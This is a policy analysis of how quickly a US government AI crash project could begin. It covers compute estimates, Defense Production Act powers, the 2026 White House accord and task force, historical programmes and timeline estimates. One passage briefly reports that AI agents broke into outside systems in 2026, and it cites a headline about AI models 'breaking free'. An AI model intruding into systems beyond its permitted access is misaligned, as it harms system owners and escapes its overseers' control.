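Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that a US project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from the Apollo programme's peak share of the US economy, which would be about $244 billion a year today:

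operations = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

- 0.8 is the share of the money that goes on hardware.
- The bracket covers three years of spending, with each year's chips providing 30% more computing per dollar than the last.
- 22 billion is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys with NVIDIA's H100 chip.
- 8.64 million is the number of seconds in a 100-day training run.
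- 0.4 is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips reach in practice.
- 2 is the gain from using less precise numbers.

The second method is based on projected NVIDIA chip sales to US companies rather than on Apollo. If the project took over nearly all of those chips, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The headline estimate lies between the two results.

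Berg and Ho think power would not be a serious obstacle. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, while companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. However, their power figure assumes 40% utilisation. If they reduced the power in proportion, 7.4 gigawatts is too low, because a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its maximum power. The cluster could then need up to 18.5 gigawatts at full draw, more than twice the new gas capacity.

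Spending since then has exceeded what a new Apollo would require. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' planned investment at about three times the $244 billion. Some of it will pay for buildings, equipment for other purposes and sites abroad, but a national project would clearly not start short of private money.

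Putting that computing in one place would take much longer. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. That is an eighth of the power Berg and Ho's cluster would need, by their figures. A project could spread its training run over several sites, but it would have to move huge amounts of data between them.

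Because private investment is so large, a national project would contribute mainly by pooling rival companies' chips for one model. Berg and Ho estimate that this pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year.

The estimate assumes ample money and political support, so it leaves out the time needed to form the project. A 100-day run that ends in 2027 has to start by late September. Before that, the project would have to obtain the chips, connect them and complete smaller trial runs, so an agreement reached in summer 2027 would almost certainly be too late.

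### Powers that could shorten the start

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main US law for directing industry in an emergency. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, loosens the rules for contracts.

| Power | What it allows | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The government can put its orders first and require companies to accept them | People to work on the project, or factories to exceed their capacity |
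| Title III | It can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | A company to take the money |
| Title VII | It can let competitors cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid | A company to join |
| Public Law 85-804 | It can amend contracts and pay in advance without following some normal rules | Congress to provide money, or a company to sign |

Priority orders would be most useful for buying chips, transformers and cooling equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find both that a material is scarce and essential to national defence and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might well pass that test. The courts have not settled whether an order could force a company to hand over a model or retrain it to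 behave differently. The law excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so a researcher who disliked the project could resign.

Title III of the Defense Production Act can expand supply, but it works slowly and has spending limits. A purchase or subsidy programme above $50 million normally needs an act of Congress, though the president can waive some of the law's conditions in an emergency. Its fund may carry over only $750 million a year in uncommitted money, while Argonne's proposed computing centre would need at least $6 billion. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal year 2027, but the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

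Money also cannot end a physical shortage quickly. In October 2026, the Trump administration offered $150 million under the Defense Production Act to increase fuel production. An energy adviser told CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*) that refineries take "months and calendar quarters" to bring units back into service. Chip factories usually take longer to build.

Voluntary agreements could let AI companies share safety findings or divide up computing power without breaking competition law. The Conference Board, a business research group, describes them as a way to coordinate companies whose cooperation might otherwise be illegal. But these agreements take time to write. The US emergency management agency's COVID-19 agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about five months after the president declared an emergency.

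Public Law 85-804 could shorten negotiations over contract terms by several weeks. It applies only during a declared national emergency, and for large commitments the government must notify Congress and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. The ordinary competition requirements would still apply, so an agency would need a separate exception to choose a company without a competition.

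None of these powers lets the president take over an AI company. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Berg and Ho's suggestion that the project could requisition electricity from nearby power plants therefore looks doubtful under the current Act. Officials could give the project's electricity orders priority, but taking over the plants would need another legal basis.

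### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The Act appears to be in force until 11 December 2026. Most of it lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of September's stopgap spending law, would move the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. The final law seems to have kept this change, since the administration invoked the Act for fuel in October.

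If Congress misses the new deadline for reauthorizing the Defense Production Act, the government would lose the act's priority and investment powers but could still use voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the provision for these agreements among the few that do not expire.

A House bill would extend the Act until 2031 and restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could meet that condition by declaring an emergency over AI, so the bill would probably not delay a determined administration by much. The House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

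### What Washington had formed by late 2026

| Arrangement | Date | Powers | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures with AI companies | Reported in August 2026 | Secret | Not public | Not public |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary; no legal force | Trump promised to name an overseer | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Coordinates agencies and writes a report | Four senior officials lead it; no other staff announced | None announced |

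The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so names that include the term don't show that the government is building anything smarter than the models already on sale.

The August arrangements are the hardest to assess. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be sensible if the measures concern weaknesses that hackers could exploit, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have accepted any firm duties.

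Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord could make companies more careful, particularly if auditors publish what they find, but it gives the government no chips, models or researchers.

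Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives no budget or staff numbers. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. If the count began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

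Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Super Intelligence Force is not an AI research laboratory. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the Force will also look at how agencies could respond better to AI incidents, but under their existing authorities.

Trump had said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, the military service he established in his first term. He told the Pentagon to create the Space Force in June 2018, but it didn't exist until December 2019, when he signed a law making it a permanent service with its own personnel. The Super Intelligence Force lacks much of this. It took only one social media post to create because it mainly brings together officials who already had jobs.

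These events are also a partial test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help bring about a government project. AI agents did break into outside systems in 2026, and the government responded with voluntary promises and a task force. A more damaging attack might produce a stronger response, and his forecast runs until the end of 2028. Still, even after a serious warning, officials have so far chosen to leave the companies in charge of development.

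### Would the conditions behind earlier programmes apply?

The fastest older programmes benefited from some combination of a clear goal, ready technology, money, control of the assets they needed and a guaranteed buyer. An emergency AI project would have these to very different degrees, depending on what it was trying to do.

Operation Warp Speed and NASA's cargo programme both had clear goals. The first needed a vaccine that regulators would authorise, and the second needed cargo delivered to a space station. Giving 100,000 officials a secure chatbot or building a cluster of a stated size is a similarly clear goal. AGI is a much worse target for a contract. Laye himself calls the concept elusive, and officials who cannot define the result will struggle to write milestones or decide when to stop paying.

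Today's models and chips are further along than reactors were in 1942, so a project that only spreads or enlarges them would have a good start. But nobody knows which research will lead to AGI, or whether more computing would be enough. Berg and Ho also warn that scaling up takes experiments that engineers must do one after another, which extra money doesn't speed up much.

Private money is plentiful, but public money would depend on Congress. The September stopgap funding measure contains the usual ban on starting new Pentagon programmes, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. But Congress can move fast in an emergency, and Aschenbrenner points out that in spring 2020 it approved spending equal to more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

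A merged project would struggle most to control the assets it needs. In 1942 no company owned a working reactor, and the army could acquire the land at Hanford. Today a few companies own the leading models, and they and the cloud providers own most of the chips. Researchers can leave, and many could not get security clearances. An agency that only buys access avoids these problems.

A guaranteed buyer also matters less to AI companies than it did to NASA's cargo suppliers, which had few other customers at first. OpenAI and Google have hundreds of millions of users, so a government contract would reduce their risk only slightly. A merger would require them to move chips and engineers away from paying customers. The government would have to compensate them, and the companies could spend months disputing the amount.

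### Why famous successes mislead

People who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo or Operation Warp Speed. Studying only successes makes it easy to mistake a common feature for a cause. Suppose governments started 40 crash programmes, ten succeeded quickly, and all ten had begun with a letter contract. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that letter contracts were decisive. But if 25 of the other 30 also began with one, then 10 of the 35 programmes with letter contracts succeeded quickly, or 29%, barely above the 25% for all 40.

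Research on large projects gives a better starting point. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) draws on records of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to repetition, since builders of a solar farm install thousands of identical panels and improve as they go.

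A cluster is built largely from identical servers, much as a solar farm is built from identical panels. Combining several companies' research teams and software on a classified network is more like a troubled computer project. These averages compare results with plans, so they reflect optimistic plans as well as slow work. Lux, for example, was finished later than planned but was still built quickly.

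Governments have also run big AI projects. Japan's trade ministry and the country's computer companies started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build machines that could reason. The US military responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Both projects had public money, capable companies and a foreign rival. They produced useful research but fell well short of their broader aims, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook much of the specialised hardware. Few people propose them as models for an AGI project, although they are closer to it in subject than a Moon landing is.

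### Estimated time to first use

The estimates below cover the time from a firm government decision to first use. They are judgements based on a small number of cases, so they have no statistical confidence levels.

| Project | Estimate | What would make it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models, unclassified work | 1–5 months | The service has no security approval |
| Existing models, classified work | 5–13 months | Engineers need new clearances |
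| Shared cluster, rented chips | 2–6 months | Other customers are using the chips |
| Shared cluster, new construction | 12–24 months | The site has no suitable building or power |
| Merged national project | 10–36 months | Congress, lawsuits and clearances |

For unclassified work, one month is realistic only if the agency already has a suitable contract and an approved service. Five months is about how long the Pentagon took to open GenAI.mil after signing its agreements. The range for classified work comes from the timeline worked out earlier and depends on whether the engineers already have clearances.

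South Korea is the best guide to how quickly a project could move with rented computing power. It chose its teams within seven weeks, and they presented their models after about six months. For new construction, Lux took 13 months and Isambard-AI took 22. xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days, so a much faster build may be possible, though probably not for a public project. A new grid connection or a federal environmental review could extend the timeline well beyond two years. Even the permitting deal that senators announced in September would allow two years for a full review, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

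A merged project would reach first use when a joint team started training on pooled chips. In the fast case, this takes ten months. Congress passes a law in one month, companies sign letter contracts in the next, and officials take eight months to clear staff and prepare a secure site. In the slow case, it takes three years, with one year each for the law, the negotiations and lawsuits, and the security work. Finishing a better model would take longer. The three-year estimate assumes that the government keeps trying, but a change of president or party could end the project before it starts.

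### Should it be slower?

A slower start gives people time to find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. A rushed AI project could give a poorly tested model access to military networks, and its staff might hesitate to report problems if their leaders believed they were racing China. Secrecy would increase these risks by keeping outside researchers, courts and most of Congress from examining the work.

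A merged project would also concentrate power and might provoke foreign governments. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that it would remove competition between developers, which is one check on any group that might misuse advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice an American crash programme and might try to sabotage it.

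Aschenbrenner replies that while officials deliberate, companies keep training more powerful models under commercial pressure, with security he considers far too weak against Chinese spies. He thinks elected governments, with their laws and courts, can control such a powerful technology better than a chief executive can. He concedes he is "not confident" a government project would handle the safety problems competently, but he trusts the companies less.

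His argument is strongest on security, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that companies cannot easily find out. It is less convincing as a case for a merger, because officials could protect data centres, require tests and inspect companies without putting all the researchers under one command, and could start much sooner.

Some delays, such as a year's wait for an appropriation, do not make a model any safer. An emergency project should still leave time to test the model, check suppliers and debate who may use the system and for what. The government could do some of this work before an emergency by drafting contracts, granting security clearances to a reserve of engineers and deciding who has the authority to stop a training run.
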